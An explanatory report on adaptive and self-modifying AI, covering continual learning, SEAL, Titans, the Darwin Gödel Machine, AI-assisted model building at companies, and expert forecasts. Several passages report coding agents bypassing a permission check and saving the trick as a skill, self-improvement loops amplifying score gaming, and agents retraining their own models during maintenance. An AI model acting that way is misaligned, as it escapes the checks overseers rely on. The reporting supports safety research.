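# When Self-Modifying AI Might Arrive, and What the Date Means for Interpretability and Governance

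## What adaptive and self-modifying AI systems are

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour lastingly in response to what it encounters after release. A self-modifying AI system helps change its own memory, its software, the numbers inside its neural network, or its successor. The models at the centre of today's AI products mostly do not change in these ways. A company trains, tests and releases a model, and the network then stays the same until the company releases another one.

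Much safety work assumes that a network stays the same after release. Researchers take a particular network apart to see how it works, and regulators ask for tests before release. Only some of this work will lose its value if networks keep changing after release, or if AI systems build new networks faster than people can examine them. How much does will depend partly on when such systems arrive, and there are several quite different kinds.

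### How a model is trained, released and used

A neural network consists of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between two nodes has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the network makes a guess, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the network responds to patterns that nobody wrote into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network whose first layers might respond to edges and whose deeper layers might respond to faces.

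The architecture is the design of the network, including its parts, how they connect, and which of them can change during use. Two models can have the same architecture even if all their weights differ. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer architecture, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

Training has two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the network broad knowledge. Post-training refines the result with chosen examples and with rewards and penalties, and it includes most of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The company then adds ordinary software around the model, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and releases the whole as an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5.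 A system can change while the model inside it stays the same.

Using the model is separate from training it. The network uses its weights to compute an answer, but doing so doesn't change them. In October 2026, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, still described released language models as largely static in this sense. Developers do update their products by gathering feedback, training the model further and replacing the old version. But people decide on each round of training and can test the result before releasing it.

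### Five levels of change

Suppose a small accounting firm uses an AI assistant to sort its clients' bills. One client, a baker, lives above her shop, so a third of her electricity bill is a private expense. The assistant files the whole bill under the business, and a bookkeeper corrects the entry. What happens to the correction depends on how the assistant can change.

1. Learning within a conversation. The correction is now part of the text that the model processes whenever it answers, so the assistant splits the baker's bills properly for the rest of the session. Next month, in a new conversation, the mistake comes back. A system that does only this is not adaptive, since nothing lasting has changed.

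2. Lasting notes and skill files. The assistant writes "Baker: one third of electricity is private" in a file, and the software puts that file in front of the model in later sessions. A skill file is a longer note that holds a procedure, such as all the steps for closing the baker's quarter. The weights are still fixed.

3. Weight updates during use. A training algorithm runs on the month's corrections and adjusts the weights themselves. The assistant now splits the bill with no note to consult. This is where most of the difficulty of continual learning lies, which means gaining lasting new abilities during use without losing old ones. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they take in new, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A month of bakers' bills might leave the assistant worse at payroll.

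4. An agent editing its own software. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and using tools, and ordinary program code governs when it calls the model, which tools it has and what it checks. Here the assistant rewrites that code. Before filing any utility bill, it now looks up whether the client's business address is also a home. The weights have not moved, but every client's bills go through the new step.

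5. AI designing and training its successor. This happens at the developer, far from the accounting firm. Copies of the model choose an architecture, assemble training data, write the training code, run it and judge the result. One morning the firm's assistant runs on a new model, which asks about shared premises as soon as it meets a new client.

If the new model is also better at building models, and builds an even better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines it as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on. The word "self" can mislead, since each system may be a different program from the last. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself.

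Chen and colleagues have a compact notation for what can change. They write an agent at step *t* as

A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W),

where Θ stands for the weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow that ties them together. An update turns A(t) into A(t+1). A note changes M, a skill file changes T, a weight update changes Θ, and an agent that edits its own software changes T or W. A successor can replace all four.

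A system need not move through the levels in order. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement along three dimensions: how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the process runs without outside help. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. For example, engineers may schedule nightly updates to an assistant's weights and give it no say in them, while letting it fully control a notes file. Some papers reserve their terms for cases like the notes file, where the assistant has control. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if the agent decides when and what to change, without a person approving each step. A memory that simply stores every conversation does not meet this definition.

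Other ladders number their levels differently. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap published by 35 Chinese researchers in September 2026, ranks systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the researchers placed 5.9% of 491 papers on their Level 5, where AI can redesign the improvement process itself. But sustaining gains across generations of models remains an open problem. A report that "Level 5" research exists can therefore be true even though no AI system has yet built its own successor unaided.

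### Where the idea comes from

The idea behind the most ambitious of the five levels goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" That question is still difficult for anyone who studies the insides of today's networks.

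The argument does not require one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which could run through a whole laboratory of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The process is recursive because the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky sharpened this point in the 2000s by separating improvement at a task from improvement in the ability to improve. For example, an assistant that gets better at bookkeeping every month is improving recursively only if it also gets better at improving. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but finds no proof so far of self-improvement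 that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates.

The strictest version of self-modification is a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world. The other searches for proofs, working from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own code and its utility, which is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

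u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ].

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E means the expected value. The machine searches for a candidate rewrite and a proof that switching to it now yields a higher u than leaving the program alone. Once it has both, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine accepts a small gain only if it can prove that switching now is better than waiting.

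A machine that must prove a change will help before making it has to reject some helpful changes, even with unlimited computing power, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A real machine would also have to reject changes it could not prove helpful in the time and memory available. Present-day systems instead try a change and keep it if the test results are good. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) lists one that checks its proposed edits with regression tests, which rerun old tasks to see whether anything has broken. Testing is practical but much weaker than proof, because a test covers only what its designers thought to measure.

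### Three distinctions that matter for safety

Two changes at the same level can pose very different risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn on the job, distinguishes such changes by three properties, each a matter of degree.

A change may be bounded or unbounded. Bounded changes can move a system only a limited distance from the version its developer tested. If the accounting assistant has a single page of notes, someone can restore the tested version by deleting the page. Weight updates that continue indefinitely can move the model arbitrarily far from the tested version, until the release tests no longer describe it.

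An agent's memory may also be readable or opaque. If the baker moves house, the bookkeeper can open the notes file and delete the outdated line. After a weight update, the same knowledge is spread over many numbers and can't be removed this way. Readable memory may not always be the efficient choice, though. The companion essay, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, predicts that some memories will work better as text and others as weights. Storing what an agent learns in ordinary files also creates a risk, because someone can easily copy the agent, including its files, without stealing the weights.

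Finally, a change may be private or shared. If the baker's correction stays with one accounting firm, a mistake affects only that firm. If the developer pools every customer's corrections into one memory or one set of weights, assistants everywhere may start taking a third of the electricity out of everyone's accounts, because of a rule that was right for the baker. A central point of Chen and colleagues' survey is that harmless information can become unsafe when a system reuses it beyond the conditions under which it was valid. Gong and colleagues describe a worse case, in which two coding agents bypass a permission check. One keeps no record of the trick, but the other saves it as a skill, scores well with it and uses it again. A model that later trains on this work may inherit the shortcut.

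### Interpretability and architecture-robust governance

Interpretability is research that explains or predicts a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher might find a pattern of activity in the network that appears whenever the assistant treats an expense as private. She can then suppress it and see whether the assistant stops splitting bills. If it does, she has evidence about what causes the behaviour, which she could not get from the assistant's answers alone. But the evidence is about one set of weights, and further training may move the pattern. A model with a different architecture may not have the parts where she found it.

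Architecture-robust governance means rules and institutions that keep working when the design or training of AI systems changes. A duty to report serious accidents is fairly robust, because it applies to transformers and to whatever replaces them. A rule that depends on what a model can do when it first goes on sale is less robust. For example, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a hypothetical model that slowly gains ability through use in a pharmaceutical company or university lab, after an auditor has checked whether it could help with biological weapons. But a rule with no technical content could outlast every change in the technology and still give engineers very little guidance.

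### Why the arrival date depends on the level

AI systems have been able to learn within a conversation for years, and assistants that keep notes and skill files are ordinary products. Agents that edit their own software also exist, at least in research. Gong and colleagues cite a coding agent that revised the code coordinating its own work, with a reported improvement in benchmark scores.

The arrival date for weight updates during use depends on what counts as arrival. If a first demonstration is enough, they arrived long ago, because researchers have experimented with continual learning for decades. A harder standard is a general-purpose model that learns from millions of users every day and stays good at everything else. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the models in those earlier experiments were nowhere near the scale of a commercial product, and some evidence suggests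 that larger language models forget more.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that it does not yet have AI that designs and trains its own successor. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, but people were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

Most published forecasts are about this last level, or about milestones on the way to it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the odds of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at better than even. Most worries about methods that assume fixed weights, however, concern weight updates during use. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warned that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model. The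 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that this matters partly because safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning changes, so a model that can forget its old skills can also forget its safety training.

The two events could come in either order. AI systems might build a successor that the developer then freezes, tests and releases, as it does today. Interpretability researchers would have new models to study more often, perhaps with unfamiliar designs, but each model would not change while they studied it. Or human researchers might solve catastrophic forgetting first, and a company might sell a model that learns from every customer while people still design its successors. The dates are probably linked, because finding better ways for models to learn during use is itself AI research.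 AI that automates such research could therefore bring continual learning soon afterwards, if it had not already arrived.

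## How AI systems change themselves today

The AI assistants on sale in late 2026 mostly change through the files and software around the model, while the weights stay as the developer left them. Published methods that let a language model update its own weights during use are still research prototypes, and they run on models far smaller than commercial ones. AI companies also use their current models to help build the next ones at full scale, but people direct that work.

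### Memory and skill files

Most assistants that keep what they learn store it in files. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in language models, describes several kinds of these files. ChatGPT and Claude turn past conversations into a user profile. Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session. They also open skill files, which are stored in folders, when a task requires them.

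All of this has to fit in the context window, the text the model can process at once. The largest windows hold about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. When a long job fills the window, the software compresses hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens. A method called Context-Folding trains the agent to summarize its own work. The agent handles a subtask in a separate branch and then keeps only a short summary of it, so it needs about a tenth as much text in the window.

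Each of these steps can lose information. Suppose the accounting assistant's note records that a third of the baker's electricity is private, but leaves out that she lives above the shop. If she moves out, the note gives the assistant no reason to stop splitting the bill. As the files pile up, the software may also fail to find the right note. Gong and colleagues describe how such errors can grow when an inaccurate summary becomes the basis for a skill. If the skill seems to work, the summary seems accurate too.

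People who say that files are enough are often making different claims. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that language models would have a "transformational impact" even if they never learned continually. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further and expects that companies can get something indistinguishable from human learning by continuing to scale up today's systems. An analogy in the *Overhang* essay supports his view: aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a model with a huge context window and good notes may not need to learn the way people do.

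The same essay also gives the main objection, which is that learning from text in the context window probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. How well a model can learn a job from notes therefore depends heavily on how much of the job someone can write down. The rule about the baker's bill fits on one line, but an experienced bookkeeper's sense that an invoice looks wrong may be impossible to convey in a file unless the model already has most of that sense from training.

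Mowshowitz's claim now looks right, since models with fixed weights already do a good part of the research at AI companies. Lambert's claim is still open, but if he is right, models that keep updating their weights could arrive late simply because few customers need them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle to changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, and a network with only two weights is enough to show it. Let the network's output be

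output = w₁·a + w₂·b,

where a and b are the inputs. It has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and it does this with both weights at 1. Now someone trains it on one new fact, that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 4.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both facts. Training on the new fact alone cannot find them, because the update doesn't take the old answer into account. Training on both examples will find them. Developers do the same on a large scale when they mix old material with new, but this takes more computation as the old material grows, and someone has to store it.

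A workaround that needs fewer resources is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and reports that one adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video. Adapters work well for small adjustments, but a large change of skill would need many more extra weights.

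Human brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Several of the newer designs use this idea of fast and slow parts.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a language model determines the content of its own next update. The model receives a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of the passage's implications. A training algorithm then trains a LoRA adapter on that list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

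An outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model tries several for each passage, and the researchers reward the one whose update raises the score most. The model then trains on its successful self-edits, so that it writes more like them. The researchers chose this simpler method because training was unstable with the two standard reinforcement learning algorithms they tried first.

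"Self-Adapting Language Models" tested SEAL on a model with about 7 billion weights. The model learned a single passage at a time in one version of the test and 200 passages at once in the other.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage plus the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
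| Passage plus notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage produced almost no gain, so most of the improvement comes from rewriting it. With one passage, the outer loop added 7.3 points over notes the model wrote before that training, but with 200 passages it added only 2.8.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, such as whether to rotate or flip the examples and how fast to learn. It made five attempts at each of eight puzzles, and 72.5% of the attempts produced a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. But the researchers had picked puzzles that a hand-tuned version could solve, so the score doesn't measure how well SEAL would do on such puzzles in general.

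SEAL still forgets what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse, although they never collapsed. SEAL is also slow, because testing one self-edit means training and evaluating a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

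SEAL also needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage, and a working accounting firm doesn't have these. The researchers suggest that the model could write the questions too. But if the model misreads the passage, it may repeat the mistake in both its notes and its questions, and then pass the test anyway.

### Titans and Hope, with memory inside the network

SEAL changes its weights in separate training runs. Titans, a design from Google Research, changes some of its weights while it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combined a transformer that looks at a limited stretch of recent text with a second, smaller network that serves as long-term memory. At each token, the system computes a key k, which works like the label on a drawer, and a value v, the contents. The memory network M should produce the value when it receives the key. Its error is

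ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².

A large error means that the input was surprising, and surprising inputs change the memory more. The update has two lines:

S(t) = η·S(t−1) − θ·∇ℓ

M(t) = (1 − α)·M(t−1) + S(t).

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the memory's weights would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. θ sets how strongly the new surprise counts. η sets how much of the previous update S carries over. This carryover, called momentum, is included because important details often come just after a surprising moment and may not be surprising themselves. The forgetting gate α sets how much of the old memory is erased, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1.

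For example, take a memory with a single weight, which starts at 0 and should learn to return 1 for the key 1. Let the step size θ be 0.1, the momentum factor η be 0.5 and the forgetting rate α be 0.1. The first gradient is −2, so the weight moves to 0.2. When the same pair comes again, the gradient is −1.6, which contributes 0.16, and momentum contributes half of the previous change, or 0.1. Forgetting reduces the old weight from 0.2 to 0.18. Adding these three numbers gives a new weight of 0.44.

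In the real system, η, θ and α vary with the input. The model learns how to set them, and how to form keys and values, during ordinary training, and what it learns there stays fixed during use. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the design to reinforcement learning and reports that, in tests with parts removed, momentum and forgetting improved on an earlier memory of this kind.

Titans models are small, with 170 million to 760 million weights, and the largest trained on 30 billion tokens. The *Overhang* essay reports that they were about as good as comparable models on ordinary language tests and clearly better on very long texts. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through a long document, a version trained for the task stayed above 90% at a million tokens.

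Those tests measure memory within one long input, not lasting learning. If the operator discards the updated memory when the session ends, the changes to the weights are lost. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, came closer to testing lasting learning. They rebuilt Titans from its description, since no official code was available, and found that the memory helped. In a film recommendation task, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.43, just short of an established system's 0.45.

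They then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly declined. One possible reason is that the frozen part keeps producing keys and values in the old way while the memory drifts. Their version was small and did not match all of Google's published scores, so a larger one might do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a memory module alone can give a model new abilities.

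Hope, the successor to Titans, can change much more of its network during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new ones. A transformer has one part that adapts to every token and keeps nothing, and another that never changes after training. Hope adds layers in between that update at different speeds. The fast layers learn new material, and the slower ones store more lasting knowledge. Hope also changes its own update rule. Extra memories, which also change during use, produce the keys, values, learning rate and rate of forgetting.

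The most interesting test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. A model that learned only through its context window lost the first language when it learned the second. A version with three levels of memory scored nearly as well as it did when learning one language alone. The researchers made this version from a Llama model with about 8 billion weights by replacing its fixed layers. The largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and still did worse than a transformer at recalling details from short texts.

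Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design was not a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still have to feed it neatly packaged data. Google's tests did not measure whether Hope could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

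A system that changes its own learning rule can also become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies Hope's self-modifying part to image recognition, found that stability required controlling the size of each step.

### Why products still share one set of weights

Even if forgetting were solved, serving a different model to each customer would be expensive. Today thousands of customers share one set of weights, so a chip can process many of their requests together. If every customer's weights differ, the chip has to process their requests separately.

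Storage is also a problem. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 16 petabytes. Titans would need less storage per user because only its memory network differs between users, though it also has to store a momentum value for every weight in that network. In Hope, almost the whole model can differ between users.

The *Overhang* essay predicts that the first uses will be where many people can share an update or where one customer can pay for a private one. A developer might train a model on each week's news and release it to everyone. A large company might pay for a model that keeps learning from its code and internal documents. The essay compares the cost with a senior engineer's salary of $200,000 or more a year, and by that comparison private weights may well be worth paying for.

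Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but in October Chen and colleagues still described released models as largely static. Google lets business customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, but a person decides on the training and starts it. Social media recommendation systems have long adapted to their users in real time, but no general-purpose assistant does so yet.

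Some companies are trying to build models that learn after release. Clark reports in his newsletter that one start-up, Noeri, wants to sell such models and complains that most AI is "trained once and then frozen".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

An agent can also improve a good deal without touching the weights, by rewriting the program around the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats the following steps:

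1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

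The last step matters because some changes help only later. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit made all the later ones harder. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make every edit, progress soon slowed. This second result is modest evidence of real recursion, since agents that had become better at coding also made better edits.

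After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. That higher score was probably inflated, as usually happens when a winner is picked by its score on a small test.

The changes were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

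But the system could not change its underlying language model or the rules for choosing which versions to modify and which new versions to keep. Zhang and colleagues write that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve, and they leave retraining that model to future work. One run took about two weeks.

Later systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. These figures don't establish a trend, because the systems used different language models and a better model raises the score by itself. The methods have also changed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, with no separate search beforehand.

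### Unreliable self-checking

Programming suits this kind of self-improvement because a computer can run the code and see whether it works. In most other work, someone has to judge the result, and if the model is the judge, its blind spots affect the process. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which the order or style of the answers swayed models acting as judges. If developers retrain the judge on the answers it preferred, the bias can get stronger with every round.

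Hard tests don't fully solve this, because an agent can also score well by skipping a security check. Zhang and colleagues warn that their loop could amplify such flaws over successive generations. They saw no harmful behaviour in their runs, which took place in sealed-off environments with time limits. One later system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only if it also passes an evaluation that the agent can't see, which makes the score harder to game.

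### AI building its successors inside companies

The companies that warn about self-improving AI are also trying to build it, according to *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME. AI's part in this work has grown in stages. Anthropic says its staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 handed whole files to coding agents.

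According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September 2026. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, under human supervision. The 26% figure is far below Claude's share of the company's new code, but it is probably the better guide to how close Anthropic is to a model that builds its successor, because writing code is only part of building a model.

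OpenAI's records are similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company sorted its agents' work into six research phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August 2026, its researchers gave agents longer and harder tasks, mostly in building and running experiments. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

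Some public claims about AI improving itself sound bigger than this, but they are consistent with people choosing the research questions and approving the results. OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself, and Google DeepMind said that one of its models made its own training more efficient. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calling recursive self-improvement "a present phenomenon" in the broadest sense.

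Maintaining a model may also be harder to separate from changing it than the companies assume in their procedures. The security company Irregular found in September 2026 that agents can retrain their own models during maintenance.

Investors are betting that humans will play a smaller role in changing AI systems. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to apply its automated research system to its own architectures first.

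*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Automation might instead stall at the planning stage, where agents still do little. Progress on coding tasks can't show which will happen, because good research directions are much harder to test than code.

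## What surveys and individual experts predict

Coding tests can't settle when AI will take over the rest of AI research, so published dates for self-improving AI rely heavily on expert judgement. Some experts answer questions in panels and interviews, and others publish their own forecasts. Their predictions range from a few months to several decades away, largely because they are predicting different events.

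### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

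The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The question relies on time horizons, which are published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

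The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are much later. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the year this would happen if it did. Superforecasters gave the same probability and 2047.

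The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing this century. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. If we draw a straight line from 2050 to 2065, when the experts' conditional probability reaches 75%, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. AI could design its own successor well before either date, because a system that did so would not count as AGI under this definition if it were mediocre at other work, such as bookkeeping.

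The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. Its questions were meant to help assess whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities. One indicator was the share of hard problems that the best model would solve in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

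Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to AI research automation, partly because a model may speed up research considerably before it scores well.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked, or had worked, at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. The questions were open-ended, such as "How do you expect AI to accelerate AI R&D in the coming years?" The interviewers also asked whether people expected an intelligence explosion and which milestones would be signs of one. None of the questions on their list called for a year as an answer.

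Seventeen of the 25 experts described much the same path, in which AI becomes excellent at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research projects. Of the 21 who spoke clearly about obstacles, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI matched human AI researchers. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

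We can't infer from these counts what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through workshops on related topics. The other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, although the interviewers asked for people who would disagree. One researcher devised the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts into some of them. The study is more useful for its arguments and its list of milestones.

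In August 2026, Field (2026) revisited those milestones in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and judged that AI had passed several. One was top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this is weak evidence of new progress because one participant had already cited it as a recent result during the interviews. Field's other examples are systems that do research by themselves. The company Sakana built one that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built one in which an agent repeatedly changes some training code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change.

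Other milestones were only partly met. One participant wanted to see an AI train a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely alone, even if unreliably. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes a test in which agents post-train open models with up to 4 billion weights. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human experts had trained. The agents also started from models that were already pre-trained, and pre-training is most of the work.

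Another participant was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate, and guessed that it was five doublings away. This researcher assumed four months per doubling, which would get AI there in about spring 2027. Five doublings below 40 hours is 1.25 hours, so on this forecast the best models would have reached about 5 hours by May 2026. Clark's figure for that month was about 12 hours.

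One researcher named milestones that would directly affect interpretability. First, people would be unable to understand how a model works at all. Next, a model would stop using a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Outsiders may also learn late that AI has passed a milestone. Of the 20 participants who spoke clearly about release, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Field thinks it is increasingly the norm for companies to keep their strongest models internal.

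### A small survey on continual learning

There is even less survey evidence on models that keep learning during use. A 2026 series of essays on continual learning includes answers from nine AI safety researchers to a survey that its writers described as fairly low-effort. Respondents could skip any question, so only six or seven answered each of the main forecasting questions.

In one survey, five of seven respondents saw less than a 50% chance that agents capable of efficient continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three of those five put the chance below 30%. One respondent expected such agents to take 10 to 15 years. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI, defined as AI able to do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, would be a continual learner.

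Majorities this small provide almost no evidence of what the field thinks. If safety researchers were evenly split, seven of them picked at random would divide 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, and six would divide at least 4–2 about 69% of the time. These nine were not a random sample. They had no common view either, with their answers to each forecasting question spread over 70 percentage points.

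### Dates from individual experts

Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 30% chance that a model will train its own successor by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028. He argues that AI research is mostly patient engineering, which AI now does well, with an occasional new idea such as the transformer. His 2027 estimate is lower because he doesn't think AI has yet shown that kind of creativity. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency.

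The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel used to think the main obstacle was continual learning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he compared today's models to saxophone students who each get only one attempt, with the teacher writing down what went wrong for the next student to read. He thought no student could learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). AI's success in mathematics had changed his mind. He argues that AI research suits AI models even better than mathematics does, because companies mostly want methods that work and can test whether they do, whereas mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true.

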